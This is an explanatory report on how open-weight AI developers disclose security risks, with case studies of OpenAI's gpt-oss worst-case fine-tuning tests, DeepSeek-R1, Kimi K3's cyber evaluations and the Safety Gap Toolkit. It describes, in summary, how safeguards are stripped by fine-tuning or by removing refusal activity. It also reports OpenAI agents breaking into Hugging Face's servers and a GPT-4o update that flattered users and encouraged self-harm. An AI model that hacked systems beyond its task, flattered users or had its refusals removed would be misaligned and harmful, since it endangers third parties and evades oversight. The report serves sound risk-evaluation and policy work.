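# Disclosure of security risks by open-source AI developers

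## What open developers could disclose, to whom and when

Companies and research groups that build artificial intelligence (AI) models release them in two main ways. Some keep the model on their own servers and sell access through an app or a programming interface. Others publish the model itself, so anyone can download it, run it on their own hardware, alter it and pass it on. Either kind of developer may know something relevant to security, such as a defect that an attacker could exploit, a model ability that would help an attacker, or a break-in during development. Disclosing this information to others matters a lot when developers publish a model, because they lose control of it once they release it.

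People who download a model get its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that training adjusts and that determine the model's output for a given input. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the research with more than 100 contributors, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call a model open-weight when its weights are publicly available. They describe a scale of access. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Further along, customers can use it through an app, then through their own code, and then they can fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. Models with downloadable weights, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, come next. At the open end, the developer releases the weights, training data and code with no restrictions on use.

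Open-source AI is a narrower category than open-weight AI, although companies and journalists often use the terms interchangeably. An open-source licence lets anyone use, study, change and share the work, and strict definitions for AI require more than the weights. Bengio and colleagues explain that Llama does not meet that standard because Meta published no training code and attached restrictive licence conditions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, instead treats openness as a spectrum that depends on which components a developer releases and under what licence. Legislators, including those in the EU, have added their own definitions.

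A traditional open-source licence also limits what a developer can forbid, because it cannot exclude a field of use, such as hacking or weapons work. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models, as of January 2026, on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They found that 61.4% had permissive licences and only 21.2% came with an acceptable-use policy. They also doubt that such a policy binds anyone unless the licence includes it.

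An open developer publishes the weights of its model, while a closed developer offers its model only through a service it controls. A company can be both, depending on the model. OpenAI sells access to GPT-5, but in August 2025 it published the weights of two other models, called gpt-oss.

### Why nobody can take a release back

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that was being downloaded more than three million times a month when the paper was written. Hosting sites can delete the files, which stops many casual users, but copies remain on private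 disks and other sites.

Open-weight developers also can't monitor people who run their models at home, because those requests never reach the developer. A closed developer sees the requests sent to its servers and can block the people who send them. Anthropic blocked accounts whose use of its Claude models could have supported biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Developers can publish filters alongside the weights, but anyone who has the weights can switch the filters off, and fine-tuning can make the model stop refusing harmful requests. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", a term for models altered to stop them refusing requests.

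An open developer can publish a corrected version of a model, but it cannot make anyone install it. Tse and colleagues point out that many applications may be built on a few base models, so one unrepaired flaw can appear in many products at once. After release, the developer can send little more than information to people who hold copies, and it usually does not know who they are.

### Three kinds of security risk

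A flaw is a defect that someone can exploit. It may be in the weights, such as a hidden backdoor, or in the files and software that people use to run them. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) describes a flaw in Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models. Researchers at the firm Pluto found that a malicious model could run an attacker's code on the computer of anyone who loaded it with a vulnerable version, even when the user had set the library to refuse code from the model's publisher. Users may also download a fake copy of a model. The Hacker News (2026) described a fake of OpenAI's open-weight Privacy Filter that installed information-stealing software on Windows machines. It copied OpenAI's description word for word, so good documentation doesn't prove that a file is genuine.

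A dangerous capability is something a model can do that would materially help a person cause serious harm, even if nothing in the model is broken. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a tracking page by a research institute, lists an October 2026 report on GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai. The model used security fixes for the Firefox browser, which were public but had not yet reached users, to build working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. A programmer cannot patch that ability like a bug, and people who defend software want much the same skill. With open weights, the relevant capabilities also include those a skilled outsider could train into the model later, so some developers run a worst-case fine-tuning test on their own model before release.

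The third kind of risk is an incident during development, either a breach or an escape from a test environment, that happens before or apart from any release. In one case, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with computer tools) hacked into Hugging Face's servers. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified the work as an attack. Outsiders with enough skill can look for flaws and dangerous capabilities in published weights, but studying the weights may not reveal an incident at the developer.

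Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so translators into English have to choose between them. Sixth Tone, an English-language news site based in China, explains AI safety as human control over AI, and AI security as covering cybersecurity and the security of content. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a draft national standard, has "security" in its official English title. The translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology mostly uses "safety", because the draft mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems. The draft also covers software vulnerabilities, training data and politically forbidden content. A Chinese duty to report *anquan* risks could therefore cover much more than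 what an English-speaking engineer would call a security flaw, and readers can't tell how much more from the translated word alone.

### The choices in a disclosure rule

A legislature writing a disclosure rule, or a company setting its own policy, has to decide who must disclose risks. The original developer is the obvious candidate, since it knows the training data and has its own test results. But other people can adapt, host or build on an open-weight model, and they may have risks of their own to report. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training, as Tse and colleagues note, and when it does, the original developer's results no longer describe the copy in use. The EU and California also apply their main duties only to models trained with more than a threshold amount of computation, which Chae and colleagues give as 10<sup>25</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations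 (FLOP) respectively. Most open models fall far below both thresholds.

A developer that finds its model can write working exploits could announce only that the risk exists. It could also publish the test results, the method (the prompts or training that brought the ability out), or the remedy, if there is one. Each added detail helps readers, but it can also help attackers. Even a remedy can do so; the Firefox attacks, for example, began from published fixes. Test results also need to be compared with what existing models and tools can do, because the risk a release adds (its marginal risk) may be small. That comparison is hard, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a series of small additions can amount to a large one.

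A developer can safely tell some audiences more than others. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, names government, the public and civil society as possible recipients. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more detailed scheme, in which developers would give commercially sensitive details of current and upcoming training runs only to governments. They would share risk assessments, evidence of dangerous capabilities, and information about incidents, near misses and safeguards with governments, vetted independent experts, and other developers that contribute information in return. The scheme does not include the general public. That may suit a closed developer, which can act on expert advice and change its own service. It suits open weights less well, because the person who has to act is often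 someone unknown to the developer who has a copy of the model and would not receive a confidential report.

Developers usually inform the public through a model card, which describes a model's uses, tests and limits. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues developed the format at Google in 2019, and Hugging Face later built it into its site. A system card is usually a longer document on safety testing. Chae and colleagues found cards for 498 of the 500 popular open models they studied, but only 376 had fields specific to safety. Many of those held general warnings that the model "may generate harmful content", with no description of how anyone had tested it or when its safeguards failed. A model's popularity barely predicted how much its card covered. Chae and colleagues measured coverage by counting keywords, which credits a card for merely mentioning a risk, so disclosure is probably worse than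 their counts suggest. A narrower review in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* looked for evidence that developers had tested the effects of tampering with the weights. Among the open models it covered, only gpt-oss came with such tests.

Developers can also choose when to report, whether during development, at release or afterwards. Kolt and colleagues want evaluation results from both before and after deployment. For a closed developer these are stages in a continuing process, but an open developer cannot recall the weights once they are public. Warning outside experts before release can still lead to a delay, more safety work or a staged release, in which successively larger groups get access before the weights are published or instead of the weights being published. A warning after release can only change what other people do, but it is still worth giving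 because researchers keep finding new ways to get more out of old models.

### The case for and the case against

The basic argument for disclosure is that people who build on an open model inherit risks they cannot see. A hospital or small software company that downloads the weights rarely has the means to repeat the developer's tests. Chae and colleagues describe a "hidden heritage" problem: many models learn from the outputs of other models, and when the model card omits this, users cannot tell where the model's behaviour came from or what else came with it. One reply is that openness makes disclosure less necessary, because outsiders can inspect the weights. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made the related point in a July 2026 letter that open models let people discover and fix vulnerabilities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the claim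 that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. Bengio and colleagues take a middle position, that wider scrutiny makes it more likely that someone will find a harmful flaw but does not guarantee it. That seems right, but disclosure is still needed because outsiders may take a year to find a flaw the developer knew about at release, and everyone with a copy is exposed to the risk until then.

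The basic argument against disclosure is that it can inform attackers and takes time that small projects do not have. AI has strengthened the first worry. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, relayed a programmer's account that AI agents could find an unpatched flaw from a rough idea of what it concerned, well before the public fix. If that holds generally, even announcing that a flaw exists is risky. The second worry comes from the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) that popular projects used to receive two or three bug reports a week. Some now get hundreds at once, and a single report can take two to eight hours that nobody has set aside. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), AI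 has made candidate bugs easy to find, and the burden now lies in checking and fixing them, often on nights and weekends. Better-written reports may not help much. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of 120,918 bug reports from 101 projects, found that reports involving AI are becoming more complete and reliable, but that a more complete report is not necessarily more valid. Google paused product submissions to its reward programme for open-source vulnerabilities on 1 October 2026.

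The complaint that disclosure takes too much work is valid for volunteers who have to sort through other people's reports about ordinary software. A company that has trained and tested a frontier model already has the results, and writing them down takes comparatively little work. The burden is therefore a good reason to ask less of small projects, but it hardly excuses large developers. The risk of helping attackers is a stronger objection. Software maintainers manage it through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainer first and the public later, once a fix exists or a deadline has passed. A closed developer can repair its own servers and then publish at little risk. An open developer cannot wait until publishing is that safe, because some copies of its model will stay unrepaired however long it stays quiet, and their owners cannot guard against a flaw they don't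 know about.

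## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing the worst case before releasing weights

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only a much smaller version. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) cites "concerns about malicious applications of the technology" and calls the limited release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019), OpenAI's own account of the release, lists fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media among the company's fears.

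OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes and published them one at a time. It released the smallest, with 124 million parameters (another word for weights), in February. The 355-million version followed in May, with sample outputs from all four sizes so that others could train software to detect machine-written text. OpenAI released the 774-million version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, nine months after the announcement. Solaiman and colleagues present this as a staged release from the start, but MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI at first simply withheld the full model and adopted the idea of staged release only in May. Z.ai revived staged release in 2026 for GLM-5.3.

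Between stages of GPT-2's release, OpenAI watched online forums for signs of misuse and gave four universities and institutes access to the larger versions for research. Solaiman and colleagues reported that OpenAI found people discussing misuse but no one carrying it out. The discussion had died down by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical skill. OpenAI attributed their interest to press coverage of its own announcement. It also admitted that this monitoring would probably miss governments and sophisticated criminal groups.

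The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said OpenAI's release strategy for GPT-2 could have been much better, whether or not withholding the model was right, and objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* called for full release. The magazine also published a defence of withholding the model, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that AI research could only continue sustainably if researchers considered how people might misuse what they released. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) made a case for release, though its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI had made the wrong decision.

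Other groups soon made the secrecy less useful. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could, and a student in Munich replicated GPT-2 but decided not to publish it. By the time of the full release, Solaiman and colleagues accepted that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy. I think EFF had the better argument about disclosure, regardless of whether the release itself was right.

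With gpt-oss, OpenAI published a test that measured the danger, which it had not done when it announced a danger six years earlier, in February 2019.

### Why testing the released model is not enough

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for additional safety testing and released it on 5 August in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Testing focused on the larger, more capable model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the main experiment. Developers of earlier open models had usually estimated harm by counting how often the model refused unsafe requests. This method tests the model only as released, but an attacker with the weights can train it further, so its refusals indicate little about what the attacker could eventually get from it.

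The difference was large on one biology test, which asks long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. OpenAI put the expert score at about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while a copy that OpenAI had trained to stop refusing and to do better at biology scored above the experts. From the first score alone, the model would have seemed useless for creating a biological threat.

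OpenAI calls the procedure malicious fine-tuning. It made one version of the model that almost never refused, and trained others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. It assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, also covers AI systems that improve themselves. Wallace and colleagues did not test for this because the model was far from the danger level and they thought a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

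OpenAI then compared the altered models with models attackers could already use: three open models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and its own closed model, o3. For biology, it used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the public version.

### What the tests found

Under the framework, a capability is "High" if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 below this level, so a score below o3's counted as reassuring.

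| Biology test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Altered gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | 20% | Above | Within the margin of error of all three |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | 54% | Below | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
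| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Significantly better |

The altered model scored one point above o3 on the multiple-choice test and below it on the other three. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on these and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

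Extra training made little difference in cybersecurity. OpenAI used 264 hacking puzzles for training and kept a professional-level set for the final test. The altered model's improvement on that set was within the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to reach 75% on the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching code offline but would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Ordinary progress in AI agents could remove those weaknesses without any training in hacking, so the result is less reassuring for later models.

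OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions behind the release. The first was whether an attacker could bring the model up to High, and OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not done so. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI decided this was unlikely, because on most tests another open model already scored at or near the same level. Wallace and colleagues say these findings "contributed to" the decision to release, alongside other considerations.

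Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of the model, while the model card covers the version OpenAI released. In the card, o3 outscores the model on the multiple-choice test as well. The two documents also describe the same 54% expert score differently, one as the 80th percentile and the other as the consensus. Neither discrepancy overturns the conclusion, but the second makes it harder to know what standard the model failed to match.

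The experiment also may not have tested the worst case, because a determined attacker might do better. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small, their tools were simple, and their cybersecurity data contained no examples of real, previously unknown vulnerabilities. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but cannot show it is safe.

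### What outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR (a nonprofit that evaluates AI models) and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports acting on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers marked as highly urgent. It added training data on finding errors in lab protocols and a new test based on protocols that are not available online. It also separated failures caused by refusal from those caused by lack of ability, and explained its assumptions about attackers more clearly.

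OpenAI turned down three urgent recommendations from reviewers. The first was to run all the tests with a more elaborate setup, in which the model makes several attempts and picks the best. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little gain. The second was to drop the test on published lab protocols from OpenAI's criteria because it covers real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it measured something the other tests did not. The third was to further compare refusals in open and closed models, which OpenAI thought would reveal little because closed models already answered most of the test questions.

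METR (2025) published its own account, which is more useful than the model card for judging how independent the review was. METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations. It says OpenAI counted nine of these as adopted, though METR's own table adds up to eight. The review was narrow. OpenAI asked for improvements it could make to the tests within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. A nondisclosure agreement also gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account.

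The main disagreement was over the criteria for High. METR asked OpenAI to state them clearly, including which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI first described its decision as a holistic process, then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR originally mentioned differences between the draft and final papers on this point, but removed the reference at the request of OpenAI, which considers drafts confidential.

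Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises the whole approach as a moving target that depends on internal frameworks and lacks external oversight. The oversight criticism is partly right. Outsiders improved the tests, but none could block the release, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it applied its thresholds as first written.

### Which details help attackers

OpenAI's handling of gpt-oss gives a fairly concrete answer to the worry that disclosure informs attackers. OpenAI was right to withhold the altered models, which an attacker could have used immediately, to keep some training data private, and to describe its methods only in general terms. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of the biology data takes more expertise than a novice is likely to have, so publishing it could have given novices the part they would find hardest to produce themselves.

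Knowing how a model scores against human experts, by contrast, does not make the model more capable. Comparing scores might help an attacker choose between models, but only a little if several open models score about the same. If one model were far ahead, the comparison would help attackers more, but it would also be a strong reason to reconsider the release.

Some of the most useful disclosures are about failures. OpenAI filtered biological material out of gpt-oss's training data, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. Other developers can learn from this not to assume that such a filter works. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* contrasts this result with studies in which filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of dangerous biology.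 The difference may lie in how developers filter the data, but model cards often omit how much they removed, which makes the results hard to compare.

Companies that build on gpt-oss also need to know about its ordinary weaknesses. OpenAI reports that the models are worse than o4-mini at following a company's instructions when a user's request conflicts with them. An attacker could make some use of this information, but would probably discover the weakness after a few attempts. A company that did not know about it might rely on written instructions as its main protection. OpenAI also warns developers not to show users the models' raw reasoning without filtering it.

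Withholding the thresholds is harder to defend on security grounds. A threshold only determines how the developer will interpret a score, so it is difficult to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing it. Developers do have practical reasons to keep thresholds flexible, since new tests appear and old ones become too easy. As a compromise, METR suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests.

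Developers can also share sensitive methods with reviewers without publishing them. METR saw unpublished descriptions of the training data and transcripts of earlier tests. But this means relying on reviewers whom the developer chose and whose reports it can edit, so it works best for details that really would help an attacker.

### Marginal risk, and how it adds up

OpenAI's second question was about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that people should judge the risks of openness this way. This makes sense because withholding a model achieves little if an attacker can download an equally capable one.

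Each release becomes part of the comparison for the next. If every new open model scores three points higher than the previous best on a test of dangerous biology, each developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but after ten releases the best open model scores 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend considering absolute risk too, so that a series of modest releases does not reach High.

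OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking when they came out during testing. These newer models supported OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss would not significantly advance open models in biology. They made releasing the weights easier to justify, even though gpt-oss itself was no safer. A careful developer's decision to release weights can therefore depend on how careful its competitors have been.

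The baseline has moved much further since. In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues rated every model they had evaluated well below High in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) later found that GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cybersecurity tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February 2026. A developer using GLM-5.2 as its baseline could describe a release as marginal even if the same release would have been a large jump a year earlier.

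Comparisons with closed models can also mislead because attackers may not be able to easily use a closed model's abilities. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on cybersecurity and biology tasks and refused none of the tasks it was given. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cybersecurity test. When a closed model's safeguards work that well, a less capable open model can give attackers more practical help.

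Tse and colleagues propose the most intensive testing, with outside audits, for open models that are more capable than the best closed models, and only simplified evaluation for models well below that level. This spares small projects from requirements they could not meet. But because closed models keep improving, a model with a given dangerous ability could move from the strictest category to the lightest just by being released later. They accept that a comparison at release does not determine how much harm a model can later cause, and suggest tying new evaluations to changes in capability. A fixed limit on absolute capability would address the problem more directly.

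### How many developers run such tests

Few open developers have followed OpenAI's example. Transformer notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of the paper's evaluation approaches (PE1 to PE4), and most met none. The paper argues that developers still rely on practices designed for closed models, which do not account for the risks of publishing weights.

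They propose evaluations proportionate to those risks. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains what proportionate means for AI evaluations in general. A test has to be informative enough to be worth running, and it should not use more resources than an equally informative one. Evaluators can begin with simple tests and move to more demanding ones if the results are unclear, the model gets nearly everything right, or the risk looks higher than expected. This would let the developer of a weak model stop early, while a developer near the frontier might need to run something like OpenAI's full experiment.

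Zhang adds that developers should specify the attacker before they begin, including the attacker's skills, money and available time. Otherwise, a developer could assume a weak attacker and get a reassuring answer. OpenAI described its attacker, but METR points out that the description excludes some plausible cases. For example, a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, and a malicious user could then start from that more capable version without paying for the retraining.

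## DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3: what the developers published and what outsiders found

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published the weights of R1 in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working before it answers, and it came close to the best closed models of the time. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen et al., 2025) reviewed what three leading open-weight developers had disclosed about dangerous capabilities and found that DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for R1 or its other models. The review covers roughly the first six months after R1's release, since it was written in July 2025, two months before the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper.

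The other two developers had disclosed a little more. Meta reported that it had evaluated its Llama models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but published neither the methods nor the results. A brief safety section in Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 showed that the model rarely complied with requests about crime, fraud, pornography or privacy. Those are mostly content-moderation topics, which are very different from helping someone build a weapon. As far as Dombrowski and colleagues knew, neither company had tested its models after trying to remove their safeguards.

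The survey is only a few paragraphs long, and it helps to justify a testing tool that Dombrowski and colleagues had built, so they had some reason to look for a gap. But their claims are about what companies had published, and any of the three companies could have refuted them by pointing to a document.

A business choosing R1 in early 2025 therefore had to test the model itself or wait for someone else to do it. One outside test came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce. It covered R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 on 19 benchmarks, according to Longterm Wiki's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. R1-0528 is an update named for its date, 28 May, so the test came at least four months after R1's original release. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption,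 and warned that security shortcomings and censorship could create risks for application developers, consumers and US national security.

CAISI has an interest in the result. It belongs to a department that promotes American business, and its summary lists DeepSeek's security, cost and adoption together. That is a reason to check the numbers rather than ignore them. Because the weights are open, sceptics can download the same models and rerun any public tests.

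CAISI has since tested some Chinese models much sooner after release. Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI evaluated it that month. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published its evaluation on 1 May.

### What Moonshot published with Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), a discussion from Tsinghua University, calls it the largest open-weight model to date. At first people could use it only through Moonshot's website, apps and programming interface. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), said that the weights would be released by 27 July and that a technical report would give further details of the training and evaluations. The public could therefore use K3 for 11 days before Moonshot published those details.

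Moonshot AI published a model card, *Kimi K3*, which Dell also hosts for customers who want to run the model on Dell servers. The card describes the model's design, explains how to run it and gives scores on 45 benchmarks, including tests of programming, web research, legal work, spreadsheets and reading charts. It has no section on cyberattacks, biological weapons or any other misuse, and it gives no results for how often K3 refuses harmful requests or what someone could get it to do after further training.

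The card comes closest to the subject in a footnote about an in-house programming benchmark that includes some cybersecurity and safety tasks. Moonshot counted how often competing models declined these tasks, presumably because refusals lower a score:

| Model | Tasks affected, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 refusal and 13 fallbacks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 refusals linked to its cyber safeguards |
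| GPT-5.5 | 3 refusals |
| Kimi K3 | No figure given |

A fallback seems to mean that the service handed the task to a different model. The footnote makes the comparison of programming scores fairer and shows that Moonshot had a simple way to count refusals. A reader would learn more about the safeguards of K3's American competitors than about K3's own.

The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), came out on 27 July. Its abstract claims results near the frontier in coding, agentic work, knowledge, reasoning and vision, and does not mention safety. The full report apparently includes a two-tier cybersecurity evaluation, which the newsletter arxiviq summarises in a post also titled *Kimi K3*. In the first tier, K3 found 16 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software. In the second, it had to turn vulnerabilities into working attacks. Some of these tasks involved privilege escalation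 in an operating system's kernel, which lets someone with limited access take control of the whole machine. K3 failed to produce a working exploit in 75% of the kernel cases, which implies it succeeded in about a quarter.

arxiviq also lists why K3 failed. It got partway through an attack and could not finish, chose a poor strategy against the system's defences, became stuck in fruitless debugging, or submitted an answer without checking it properly. OpenAI saw similar weaknesses in gpt-oss, and here too general progress in AI agents could soon lower the 75% failure rate.

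If arxiviq's summary is right, Moonshot disclosed a dangerous capability in its long technical report. The card that people see when they download the model links to the report but does not mention these results. The summary describes no biology tests and no tests of a deliberately retrained K3, though it may have left some out. It also does not mention whether Moonshot told the maintainers of the affected software about the 16 vulnerabilities. This matters to anyone who relies on that software, because other people can now use K3 to search for the same flaws.

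### What outside testers found in Kimi K3

The British and American governments published the results of a joint test of K3 on 23 July, one week after its launch. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers two exercises.

The first used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model can develop each one into an attack. The steps range from early ones, such as reproducing a crash, to arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which in June had been the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 vulnerabilities, while the most capable models achieved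 it on an average of 20.

The other exercise, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable US models step 28.5. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 of 32 means doing less than half the work.

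K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had done so in earlier tests, and the best two succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial network access. For an attacker who can keep trying, one success in ten may matter more than an average of 17 steps. But the simulation's designers had built in a route to the end, and there were no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, the nine failed attempts might have alerted someone.

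K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this, but the institutes tested US closed models with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. Customers cannot switch those safeguards off, so, as with GLM-5.2, an ordinary criminal might still get more help from K3 than from a stronger closed model.

UK AISI and CAISI call their results preliminary. The way K3 was hosted at the time limited which tests they could run, and they estimated its overall cyber capability from ExploitBench alone, while estimates for other models drew on more tasks. They did not report on biology. Their ExploitBench result also looks more reassuring than Moonshot's own test as arxiviq describes it. K3 completed no full attacks on the browser engine in ExploitBench, but apparently completed some on operating-system kernels in Moonshot's test. The results are compatible because the targets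 differ, but someone who read only the government test would miss an ability that Moonshot had already found.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports how K3 performed on three sets of tests, which the security company Irregular ran on its own hardware. K3 solved several short technical challenges, including some on browser exploitation and forged security certificates. It was also the first open-weight model that Irregular had seen solve a challenge in CyScenarioBench, a set of longer attacks across several systems. GLM-5.2 had solved none. On the hardest set, FrontierCyber, which involves open-ended research on real targets, K3 made progress but had no verified successes.

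Irregular reports that at the end of 2025, every model with a public result scored zero on CyScenarioBench. Closed models began solving challenges in early 2026, and K3 followed within months. Irregular does not state how many challenges K3 solved or how many attempts it made, so readers can't tell whether K3 succeeds reliably or succeeded once by chance. Irregular also works for developers of closed models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) names it as the company that tested a closed model for Meta. Irregular's conclusion that the strongest closed models still have a clear advantage suits such clients, although UK AISI and CAISI reached the same conclusion with different tests.

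### Whether publishing weights is itself disclosure

R1 lends some support to the argument that developers of open models need to disclose less because outsiders can study the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* says that R1's release enabled independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Researchers could begin without DeepSeek's permission or a special agreement.

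Outsiders who have a model's weights can run tests that they could not run through an app. Dombrowski and colleagues built the Safety Gap Toolkit to measure how much danger a model's refusals conceal. The toolkit tests the model as released, removes its safeguards, and tests it again. It removes the safeguards either by fine-tuning the model on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, or by finding the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing and removing it from the weights.

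Each test has two parts. One measures how often the model complies with harmful requests, using 1,111 questions about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The other measures what the model knows, using multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but cover related knowledge. The toolkit reads the probability the model assigns to each option, so it gets an answer even when the model would have refused. Dombrowski and colleagues then multiply the two results:

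effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

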